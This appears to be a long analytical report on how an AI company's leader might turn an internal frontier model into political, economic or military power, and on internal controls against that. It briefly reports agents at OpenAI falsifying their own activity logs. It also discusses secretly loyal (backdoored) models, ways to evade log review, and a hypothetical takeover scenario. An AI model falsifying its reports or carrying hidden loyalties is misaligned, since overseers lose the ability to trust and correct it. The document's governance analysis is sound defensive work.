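A leader who cannot force people to cooperate might try to convince them. Researchers have mostly studied AI persuasion by asking people about a political issue, having them talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then asking again. The largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), tested 19 models on 707 issues with 76,977 adults in Britain. One conversation with a leading model, lasting nine minutes on average, moved opinions by about nine to 12 points on a 100-point scale. A 200-word message from similar models moved them by about seven.

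A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the original change in their views. At that rate, a shift of ten points would shrink to about four.

Leaders with a better model would have only a small advantage in persuasion, because persuasiveness grew slowly with model size. Using ten times as much computing power in training adds an estimated 1.6 points or so. Two versions of GPT-4o, assumed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Telling a model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

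The researchers then trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. Before each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about six points to nine, level with a version of GPT-4o. A leader's opponents could do the same without access to anyone's internal model, but they would need data. The researchers trained their predictor on more than 56,000 conversations, and a company with a popular chatbot has far more than that.

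These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may differ more. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that Claude models tended to persuade people more than models from OpenAI, Google or xAI. All the models tested were on sale, so the study doesn't measure the advantage a developer could get from a model it keeps internal.

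#### From opinions to actions

A leader would usually want people to do something, such as vote or put pressure on a legislator. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk to a chatbot for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. People who had discussed a petition were more likely to sign it than people who had discussed something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

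The chatbots that changed opinions most did not get the most petition signatures. Presenting facts worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so an AI campaign might do more to mobilise a leader's supporters than to win over opponents. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants were paid to have the conversation.

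#### A persuasive model and a popular product

People rarely choose to discuss politics with a chatbot that is trying to change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people don't know a chatbot is trying to persuade them. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in three American states use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others kept the ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

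Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion shifted answers by one percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21.

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open version. Velez and colleagues estimate that receiving a covert argument shifted people's views by just 0.068 standard deviations. Users of the covert version rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they did not use it any less during the study.

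A determined company might have a larger effect. The researchers changed only their chatbot's instructions, which told it to be discreet, whereas a company could train the model to persuade or steer it towards favourable sources. But the researchers picked an issue on which few people have firm views, and they expect smaller effects in a high-profile election.

This experiment tested the power of a product people already use, built on models anyone could buy. An executive with a billion users has that power whether or not her company keeps a better model internal. Even a tiny effect could matter at that scale. If 40 million voters used a chatbot and it moved one in a hundred of them, that would be 400,000 votes. But the experiment doesn't establish that the effect is even that large, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the one-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

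Covert persuasion through a public chatbot also leaves evidence in the chatbot's answers. Outsiders can ask it the same questions every week and look for changes. They can't test an internal model this way, but the public doesn't use it either, so its owner would have to reach voters by publishing its output through newspapers, websites or fake accounts.

#### What real influence campaigns achieved

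OpenAI's reports give some idea of how well covert campaigns work when they use AI. In October 2026 the company banned two groups of accounts, one of which belonged to Russians who ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the centre's local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The Russians used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

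The second group worked from Iran and invented seven journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million followers on Facebook. The group also posted batches of comments on social media, but few people read or answered them.

OpenAI rates the reach of such campaigns from 1 to 6. It gave the Russian campaign a 5, the first it has given, and the Iranian campaign a 4 for its articles and a 2 for its comments, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI warned that the Russians had also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI had earlier described a China-linked campaign that criticised American data centres, and found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond the campaign's own accounts.

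The same chatbot helped produce the Iranian articles and comments, so it doesn't explain the difference in reach. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert campaigns in two and a half years, and those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. AI made some of the work easier, but the campaigns reached their audiences through editors and local researchers. Even if a better model wrote a more convincing article, the model's owner would still need someone to publish it.

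These are only the campaigns OpenAI caught, and better-run ones may have gone undetected. OpenAI could catch them because the operators used its accounts. If an executive ran a similar campaign with an internal model, only her own company could notice it.

A leader might get more from persuading the few people who can stop her, such as five directors or the members of a legislative committee. None of these experiments tested a model on people like that, who have advisers and firm interests. Velez and colleagues note that people who follow politics closely tend to be the hardest to persuade. But the leader needs to persuade only a few of them, and her model could prepare for each one separately. The experiments found that personal details helped the model little, but those details were things like age, party and a short statement of opinion, and nobody has measured how much someone's private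 messages would help.

### Planning, forecasting and negotiation

Forethought expects that exclusive access to internal models would help with political strategy and with finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. The strategic work includes choosing a series of moves, predicting how opponents will respond and preparing alternatives. It also includes estimating how likely an event is, such as a court ruling against the company, and working out the least that the other side in a negotiation will accept. The legal work involves searching statutes, contracts and past cases for a power that nobody has used or a rule with a gap in it.

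Leaders already buy strategic advice from law firms, lobbyists and consultants. A model could provide it faster and on a larger scale, for example by studying the votes, donors and speeches of every member of a legislature overnight. But opponents can also hire experts and use commercially available models, so a leader gains an advantage only if her internal model's advice is better than the advice they can get.

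Forecasting is the easiest of these skills to measure. Researchers use the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)^2, where p is the forecaster's probability for an event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) collects earlier results from ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding new questions about real events. Lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121. The best models scored 0.122 when they were given a human crowd's forecast on some of the questions, and 0.136 without it. Always giving the correct outcome a 69 per cent chance would score 0.096, and always giving it 65 per cent would score about 0.122.

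In another comparison, researchers combined the forecasts of 12 models and tested them against the forecasts of a crowd of 925 people in a three-month tournament. They found no statistically significant difference in performance. The crowd's forecast was an average, so this is a better result for the models than matching a typical person.

The ForecastBench scores come from models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were more than two years old by late 2026. Newer models are far stronger in most fields and have probably improved at forecasting too. The old scores therefore don't show whether a leader's model would forecast better or worse than an expert.

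The best-known test of AI negotiation was in 2022, when Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances in private conversations and often break them. Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of people who had played more than one game. But Diplomacy has fixed rules and a small map, and its players can start again after a loss, while a leader who tries and fails to take over a company or a state might not get another chance.

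#### Why politics is hard to learn from

Politics offers little of the quick, checkable feedback that helps developers train models on code and mathematics. When a model advises on a merger, an election or a constitutional dispute, it may take years to see whether the plan worked, and the result will depend on many things besides the advice.

Suppose an ordinary adviser wins half of the close votes she works on, and a model wins 60 per cent. That advantage would be valuable but hard to detect. The ordinary adviser would win at least six out of ten votes about 38 per cent of the time by luck alone, so ten votes are weak evidence of which is better. Distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from 50 per cent takes about 200 votes at the usual statistical standards. Few politicians face 200 comparable votes in a career, and opponents who keep losing will change their tactics.

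How much a leader gains from better forecasts may also depend on how predictable social systems are. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that they are predictable only up to a point, and that nobody knows where that point is. A leader with a much more intelligent model would gain little if the best human forecasters are already close to it, but she might see opportunities that nobody else could if those forecasters are still far from it.

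The lack of feedback affects some parts of strategy more than others. Thousands of forecasting questions get an answer every year, and developers can train models on the results. A lawyer can check whether a statute has a gap, though not whether a judge will let anyone use it. People also become good strategists without hundreds of trials with clear results, by reading history and reasoning about other people. Models may be able to do the same, though their weak results on METR's tests of judgment give some reason to doubt it.

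A leader might improve her strategy more by combining it with hacking than through better reasoning alone. Much of the uncertainty in politics is about what other people privately intend, and stolen messages might reveal that when more reasoning cannot. For example, an ordinary strategist who knows how each board member plans to vote has an advantage over a brilliant one who has to guess.

### Which capability has the strongest evidence

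The evidence is strongest for hacking. A government institute tested Mythos Preview, outside firms confirmed thousands of the flaws that Anthropic's models had found, and the attack on HAWK can be run. Being first also matters most in hacking, because a secret flaw loses much of its value once other people know about it. But the institute's simulated networks had no defenders, and nobody has shown how a company could turn break-ins into lasting control.

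Researchers have run larger and better experiments on persuasion than on hacking, but the persuasion results give a leader less reason to keep a model internal. A small open-weight model could match a much larger one at persuading people, and the main obstacle was getting people to listen. A leader who wanted to influence voters would therefore gain more from her company's public chatbot than from its best unreleased model.

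The claim that AI models could outdo people at strategy is mainly an extrapolation from mathematics and coding, where models have overtaken experts, to politics, where nobody has a good way to measure skill. Models could overtake experts there too, and a leader with such a model might be the first to know. The broader argument about leaders gaining power depends heavily on this ability, because a plan to gain control needs someone to decide which secrets to steal, whom to persuade and when to act. In 2026 there was little evidence that a model could make those decisions better than an experienced politician.

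## From a capability lead to economic and political control

A leader with the best model still needs other people to pay her, obey her or at least not resist her. She could make her company economically indispensable, gain influence over governments, or take control of weapons. Success in one can help with the others, since profits pay for lobbying and factories, and a government that relies on a company may hesitate to restrain it.

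### Turning a better model into money

Suppose a company uses its best internal model to design a cheaper battery. It makes the battery through a subsidiary, spends the profits on chips, and runs more copies of the model, which design more products. Investors can speed this up by paying in advance for the profits they expect.

In 2026 Anthropic still earned its money by selling access to its models. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the three months to September, 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue grew by 47 per cent that quarter, down from 144 per cent the quarter before. If it kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, it would pass $1 trillion a year in about seven quarters. If the growth rate instead fell by a third every quarter, revenue would level off at about $40 billion a quarter.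 To take in trillions of dollars, as in Forethought's scenario, a company would therefore need growth that barely slows, or a new source of income.

Anthropic's costs grew too, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million, which Nolan suggests may reflect competition. The company has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the summer's rate. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that it owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. With bills this large, Anthropic can't easily stop selling its best products, and two or three of its suppliers could damage it badly.

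A leader who wanted money quickly might have her model trade shares and bonds. This would need no factories or customers, but large trades move prices, so a method that works with $1 billion may fail with $100 billion. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund earned about 66 per cent a year before fees for three decades, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). The firm kept the fund to around $10 billion because it could not earn that return on much more. A better model might find more opportunities, but other traders would have good models as well.

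New businesses could grow larger, though most would take time. A model might design a promising drug in a week, but the company would still need years of clinical trials before it could sell it. Software can go on sale at once, but a rival a few months behind can soon build something similar. The company's lead would therefore often be shortest in the businesses that make money fastest. Lasting dominance would more likely come from factories, mines and power stations, which neither rivals nor the leader could build in a few months.

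Other companies could also come to depend on a single developer. If a bank has built its systems around one model, the developer can raise the price, demand information or threaten to cut the bank off. The bank will give in only if switching to another model would be worse. Customers could switch fairly easily in 2026, because several companies sold models of similar quality. Switching would be harder if one company's model could do work that no other model could.

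Antitrust law is supposed to deal with companies that nobody can avoid. American law allows a company to win a monopoly by making a better product, but not to get or keep one by shutting out rivals. Courts rarely order a company to share its technology, so a developer might not break antitrust law by keeping its best model to itself. Cases also take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, when OpenAI's newest language model was GPT-3. By the time a judge decided on remedies in September 2025, OpenAI had released GPT-5. A company with a fast-growing lead could completely change the market before a court ruled on its conduct.

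### Campaign money and access to models

Companies can spend part of their profits on politics. In the United States, groups called super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the groups backed by the AI industry aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for them.

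The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. It and Public First, a network on the opposing side of the regulation debate, spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a losing candidate who had written an AI bill in New York's legislature. These figures come from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

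The groups did worse in the general election. Facing a backlash from both parties, they put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested races, and most of the Republicans they backed lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Neither these losses nor Bores's defeat shows whether the spending worked, because the Republicans might have done even worse without it and Bores might have lost anyway. Bores said his opponents' spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

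A lack of money did not hold the groups back. Anthropic alone took in as much revenue every seven hours that summer as both networks spent in the primaries. A leader could afford to spend far more, but when voters already distrust an industry, more advertising may draw attention to what the industry wants. A better model might help her choose races or write messages, though there is little evidence that models are good at political strategy.

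A company may gain more influence by deciding who gets a powerful model than by making donations. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, governments had to ask the company for access. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies and later gave government partners access. A company's leader could favour officials who helped her, or warn them that a hostile country would get ahead if they slowed her company down. Forethought adds that a leading company could lobby for rules that hold back its competitors. Such rules might look like safety measures, and some might be genuine ones.

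Dependence on a single supplier was already a problem for the Pentagon. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". The model was Claude, and officials discovered the problem during a public quarrel with Anthropic, which makes it.

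### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

In July 2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next.

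On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told defence contractors to stop doing business with it.

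Anthropic sued, and in August the district court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, which was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

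The dispute gives some reason to think states can contain AI companies. Vincent reports that within about six months the Pentagon had moved roughly 90 per cent of its classified work to other companies' models. Anthropic could not have stopped this move. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found undisputed evidence that the company cannot see the military's requests to Claude, or change or shut down a model once the military has it. The leader of an AI company therefore can't switch off an army's AI if she dislikes an order.

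But the Pentagon could act quickly because it had alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI announced its own deal at about the time the ban began. If Anthropic had been a year ahead of everyone else, the ban would have harmed the military much more. The government's response to Mythos Preview suggests this, because by 17 April, less than two months after the ban, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how they could work together on the new model. The ban also affected only sales, so it didn't limit how Anthropic's leaders used models inside the company.

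The dispute also shows how officials might get hold of a developer's capabilities. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, but the threat was that the state could make a company hand over a model on the state's terms. In June, the government went further by restricting who could use a company's models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company suspended both models for all customers rather than try to work out which users were foreign nationals.

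Unlike the ban on purchases, that order applied inside the company, so a state can evidently restrict internal use when it wants to. But barring foreign staff from a model also leaves fewer people who can see what the company's leaders do with it. Officials trying to make a company safer could therefore give its leaders more power within it.

RUSI considers state capture the more serious danger. It argues that companies without shared standards for government access must each negotiate alone, and that a company the government has just punished lacks the leverage to refuse. An ambitious official would not need to build a frontier model if he could pressure a developer into giving him special access to one.

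Buying from several companies makes it harder for any one developer or its leader to control a government, but it can also leave the country more exposed to its own officials, who can more easily replace a developer that refuses an improper request. Whether or not Anthropic's two restrictions were wise, they limited what officials could do with Claude, and the Pentagon avoided them by changing suppliers.

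### Where lawful success ends

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions after it refused to sell a product on certain terms, although it had offered to help the department move to another supplier. If no other supplier had existed, the same refusal would have worked much like a veto.

A leader's lawful success becomes a seizure of power if she gains control through deception, threats or crime, or if she uses her position to defy or disable the courts, voters and legislatures that could take her power away. The legality of an act does not settle whether it is part of a seizure of power. Forethought points out that some acts that would help a coup, such as giving a model a secret loyalty, may not be against the law.

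| What the leader does | Can others still undo it? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Grows rich from a product nobody can match | Yes, through competition, taxes and regulation | Legitimate |
| Spends openly and heavily on elections | Yes, at the next election | Legitimate, though many people would like to limit it |
| Gives early access to friendly officials and none to critics | Yes, if the public finds out | Hard case, and bribery if she gets a favour in return |
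| Refuses to supply a government that has no alternative | Not quickly | Hard case |
| Reads a regulator's stolen messages | Only if someone discovers it | Illegitimate |
| Sells an army a model that is secretly loyal to her | Probably not | Illegitimate |
| Ignores a court order to break up her company | Only by force | Seizure of power |

The hard cases matter because a leader could gain a lot of power through them alone. A government might come to depend on her company through thousands of ordinary purchases, none of which anyone would call a power grab. She would then have the means to defy a court long before she had any reason to. Forethought makes the related point that some misuse of AI looks much like lawful lobbying, and that reviewers may recognise it only after reading many sessions together.

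### Taking control of weapons

States can usually overrule rich companies because they command soldiers and police. Forethought describes three ways a company leader might overcome this advantage, all of which depend on technology that armies did not have in 2026.

The leader of an AI company could sell the military a model that is secretly loyal to her, a loyalty it inherited from earlier internal models. She would then need a way to tell the model when to act. If she had no more access to deployed models than Anthropic has, the model would have to work out when to act from ordinary information, such as news reports. That would be much harder to test in secret than a direct command.

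The leader of an AI company would not need to control most of an army to seize power. Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, told AXRP that 10 per cent of the forces might be enough if the other 90 per cent were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. That weakens the protection a country gets from using several suppliers. If four companies supplied equal shares of an army's autonomous weapons, one disloyal supplier would control 25 per cent. To keep every supplier below 10 per cent, the army would need at least 11. Weapons that resisted an illegal attempt to take power would protect the country better, but an army might not trust machines to decide when one was happening.

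Hacking would let the leader of an AI company use weapons that other companies had built. Forethought worries that many of these weapons could have the same flaws, especially if one company's AI had designed most of them in a hurry. If they did, she could disable some weapons and take over others at the same time. This would require far more hacking ability than models had shown in tests by 2026, when they had broken into undefended networks. It would also require an army that had replaced a large share of its soldiers with machines.

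The American military was not close to having an automated army in September 2026. One official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes at home with Claude what took him four hours on government systems. He could not build agents or connect a model to his email on the military's unclassified AI platform. Yet *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) found close working relationships between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These companies already supply the military and could one day build the software for an automated army.

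Third, she could build her own weapons. Forethought says that raising a private army today takes many people and a long time, and the state would notice. It argues that AI could remove both obstacles by designing new weapons in months and running robot factories without human workers. In its scenario, the government tries to break up a company that already owns a huge number of factories and robots. The chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones, which attack important officials and commanders.

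Small drones are easier to make than tanks. Ukraine's government reported that the country built more than two million drones in 2024, while at war. But it did so openly, with many companies and workers, and with parts from abroad. A secret programme would have to buy or make motors, batteries and explosives without making suppliers, customs officers or neighbours suspicious. Robots that can do all the work of a factory would make such a programme easier, but no company had them in 2026.

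Soldiers are still a strong obstacle. Davidson told AXRP that American troops strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too. He considers mature democracies quite resistant to military coups but less resistant to heads of state who remove the limits on their own power. A company's chief executive has no authority over soldiers, so she might achieve more by helping an ambitious president than by acting alone. She would then depend on the president to keep his side of the bargain.

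### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They accept that AI may change society as much as electricity did, but expect the change to take decades. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around electric motors, which took about 40 years.

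They also argue that greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring greater power. Even if a model scores higher on tests, people still decide what it may do and use AI to check it. They doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at predicting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. On this view, a leader with a private model would have a very good assistant but would still need customers, permits, suppliers and votes, and her opponents would have assistants nearly as good.

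This argument is also a reason to be careful with remedies. If governments respond to fears about AI by letting only a few trusted companies have strong models, they create the concentration of power they were trying to prevent.

The evidence from 2026 on how quickly organisations adopt AI is mixed. The official who worked 12 times as fast at home as in the office is an example of slow adoption. But Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in a year, and the Pentagon replaced most of its classified AI work in about six months. Organisations can evidently adopt AI quickly when it arrives as software and they already have a use for it. This doesn't show that they could replace soldiers or factory workers as quickly.

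Davidson's arguments in Forethought's report are relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's, although the report was published in the same month and was not written as a reply. A developer can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to change. Armies may adopt AI sooner than they would like because they fear that an enemy will do it first. And a plotter needs only a small part of an army, so she doesn't have to wait until AI has spread everywhere.

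Davidson also argues that a new ruler with sufficiently powerful AI could replace people who refused to cooperate. Without such AI, a usurper can lose power if the country refuses to work for them. He told AXRP that a military government in Ghana became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

This answer works only if AI can do most of the work that keeps a country running, including physical work. Narayanan and Kapoor think that is decades away, while Forethought thinks AI and robots that surpass people could plausibly arrive within five to ten years of 2025. Davidson's reply about research is stronger, because AI companies are automating themselves much faster than other organisations. A leader could therefore have an extremely capable model long before she had the robots to do the physical work. Until then, she would depend on roughly the same people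 and institutions as any other very rich person.

### A takeover in seven steps

Suppose that around 2030 one company fully automates AI research, and its chief executive keeps the best model for herself and a few aides. The following scenario extends Forethought's story of a company that builds a secret army. It includes the assumption that each step depends on.

1. The model designs software, materials and robots, and the company sells them at a large profit. This assumes that the designs are much better than what rivals can make, and that customers buy them quickly.
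2. The company spends its profits on factories and power stations. This assumes that it can get land, permits, machinery and electricity while it still has a lead.
3. Manufacturers and government departments come to rely on the company. This assumes that there is no good alternative, and that officials forget what the Pentagon learned in 2026 about depending on one supplier.
4. Regulators sue to break up the company, and the chief executive delays the case by hacking their messages and pressuring politicians. This assumes that the model is good at politics and that nobody discovers the hacking.
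5. A court orders the break-up. She ignores it and has her factories make weapons. This assumes that robots can do the work alone, that they obey her, and that nobody outside notices.
6. The weapons disable key officials and commanders, and she announces that she is in charge. This assumes that most of the armed forces hesitate because they think everyone else has accepted her.
7. She stays in power. This assumes that machines can replace people who refuse to work, and that other countries do not intervene.

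The first three steps could all be lawful. She clearly breaks the law at the fourth, when she hacks the regulators, and openly seizes power at the fifth. By then a court may be unable to stop her, but breaking up the company during the first step would have been hard to justify, because it had only sold good products.

The plan also takes years, because factories take years to build. If a rival is three months behind, it will have an equally good model for most of that time. It could sell the same products, offer governments an alternative and help regulators find the hacking. For the plan to work, the chief executive would need to stay years ahead of her rivals, or they would have to decide not to interfere.

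She might not need the last three steps, though. Suppose she stops after the fourth, and her company has become so important to hospitals, banks and the army that the government doesn't dare to enforce the court's order. Elections would continue and she would have no official title, but no elected official could make her obey the law. This version doesn't depend on a robot army or on soldiers hesitating. It does depend on her company being irreplaceable, and no AI developer was in 2026.

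## Controls inside a company that would bind its own leaders

A chief executive can usually change her company's internal rules, including the ones that limit her. Companies also openly change their promises when no leader is trying to gain power. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models became more dangerous. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

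Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends, but thinks they would still help. Other powerful people may resist losing the information or the vote that a safeguard gives them. A leader also finds it harder to justify removing a control that barely slows anyone's work. And some people would take power if they had an easy chance but would never go looking for one. This last reason is persuasive for an executive who drifts from harmless uses into misuse, but much less so for one who plans to seize power from the start.

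A control works best against a leader if someone she can't dismiss has to agree to its removal, or at least finds out about it.

### Records of internal use

Logs make it harder for a leader to use a model in secret. Forethought recommends that companies log internal use and look for patterns across many sessions, taking each user's job into account. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* makes a similar proposal for catching models that misbehave. It raises the concern, based on a review of the companies' public materials, that they left most internal use unmonitored.

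Anthropic's safeguards still had gaps in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the company disclosed in its August risk report that unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. The company also found an 11-month gap in the filters that block dangerous chemical and biological requests, according to a security blogger's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That gap lasted 11 months without anyone hiding it, so an executive who deliberately hid a missing safeguard might keep it hidden for longer.

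Someone also has to read the logs. If Anthropic's staff chose the 50 or so flagged transcripts they read each week at random, an executive with 20 transcripts among the 100,000 would have a 1 per cent chance of having any of them read that week, and about a 41 per cent chance over a year. If a separate team read one in ten of the flagged transcripts from senior staff, the weekly chance would rise to 88 per cent (1 − 0.9^20). Reviewers presumably pick the most worrying transcripts, but that helps only if the monitors rate political misuse as worrying.

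An executive could ask for an exemption on legal grounds, or run a copy of the model on machines that keep no logs. If an outside auditor held a second copy of the logs, the executive could not delete entries unnoticed. The company could also compare the logs with the total hours its chips ran. If the chips ran for a million hours and the logs covered 970,000, someone would have to explain the other 30,000.

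*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date. An executive who wanted 300 agents for a private project would have to state what they were for, and a false statement would later be evidence against her. The agents should not write these records. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that agents being tested at OpenAI in 2026 falsified their own activity logs.

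### Approval by more than one person

Forethought suggests that a company require permission from several people before anyone uses a helpful-only model. The company could also stop making such models. Its researchers would lose a useful tool, but there would be no such model for an executive to demand. The ban would have to cover fine-tuning, the further training that staff often give a finished model, because this can remove a model's refusals.

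A similar rule for large amounts of computing power would stop an executive from quietly assigning hundreds of agents to a project of her own. If the limit were 100 agents per project, she could get around it by running three projects with 99 agents each. The limit should therefore apply to everything one person directs, including through aides, over a month or longer.

Who the approvers are matters more than how many there are. Five vice-presidents who hope the chief executive will promote them may be a weaker check than one person whom only the board can dismiss. A leader can also claim an emergency to avoid seeking approval. The company could let her act without approval in a real emergency, as long as the board hears about it the same day and the permission soon expires.

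Requiring several people to approve a request slows work down, and Anthropic could not do it for every task it gives to roughly 30,000 research agents. A company would have to limit these approvals to rare and dangerous requests, which would also give its leaders less reason to complain about them.

### Training, model weights and audits

To make a model secretly loyal to her, a leader has to change the training data or code, get the altered model through testing and put it into use. Under separation of duties, different teams control these stages, so no single team can do them all. Forethought recommends that human teams keep this control even after AI can do all the work, and that several people review all the code. A leader could undo the separation by merging the teams or replacing them with agents that answer to her. Either change would look like an ordinary efficiency measure, so the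 company would need a rule that only the board can approve such changes.

A chief executive rarely needs to copy model weights or edit training code herself, so her company could deny her those permissions with almost no disruption to her work. She would then have to ask an engineer to do it, and the engineer could refuse or later serve as a witness.

Fingerprints make it possible to detect tampering with a finished model. Right after training, staff run the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, the fingerprint. Changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different fingerprint. If several people keep the original, they can check later that nobody has altered the model. But this check can't detect a loyalty that the model acquired during training.

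Auditors have to look for such a loyalty in other ways, and in the experiments on secret loyalty they did much better when they had the training data. Forethought proposes also giving them the training code and its full history of changes. A leader might hand over edited copies, but the company could guard against this by fingerprinting its data and code as training begins and giving the auditors the fingerprints, so they could check that they had received the originals. If the leader refused to hand anything over, the auditors could report that.

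Forethought also recommends that testers try, under realistic conditions, to obtain an unrestricted model and plant a secret loyalty. The company could test whether its controls would stop a leader by giving the testers the chief executive's account and letting them send orders in her name.

### A board with its own access

Someone has to receive the warnings from these controls. Forethought recommends a strong, independent board. Directors can't check management if they see only what management shows them, so they need to be able to read the logs and talk to the reviewers and auditors without the chief executive's permission.

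In April 2026, Anthropic took a step toward binding its own leaders by changing its scaling policy. Under the new policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of the company's risk reports, approves the choice of reviewers, and gets regular briefings. Management couldn't take these powers away without the trust noticing. But if a risk report doesn't discuss how executives use models, its reviewers have little reason to ask about it.

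Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish a governance map, which would list who holds each important power, who can override that person and who must hear about it. Their list of powers covers starting very large training runs, releasing highly capable models and letting agents work outside a closed test environment. It doesn't cover an executive's private use of a model, but a company could add entries such as these invented ones:

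| Decision | Who decides | Who can override them | Who hears about an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving someone a helpful-only model | Heads of security and safety, together | The board's safety committee | The outside auditor |
| Assigning more than 100 agents to one person | Heads of research and finance, together | The board's safety committee | The full board |
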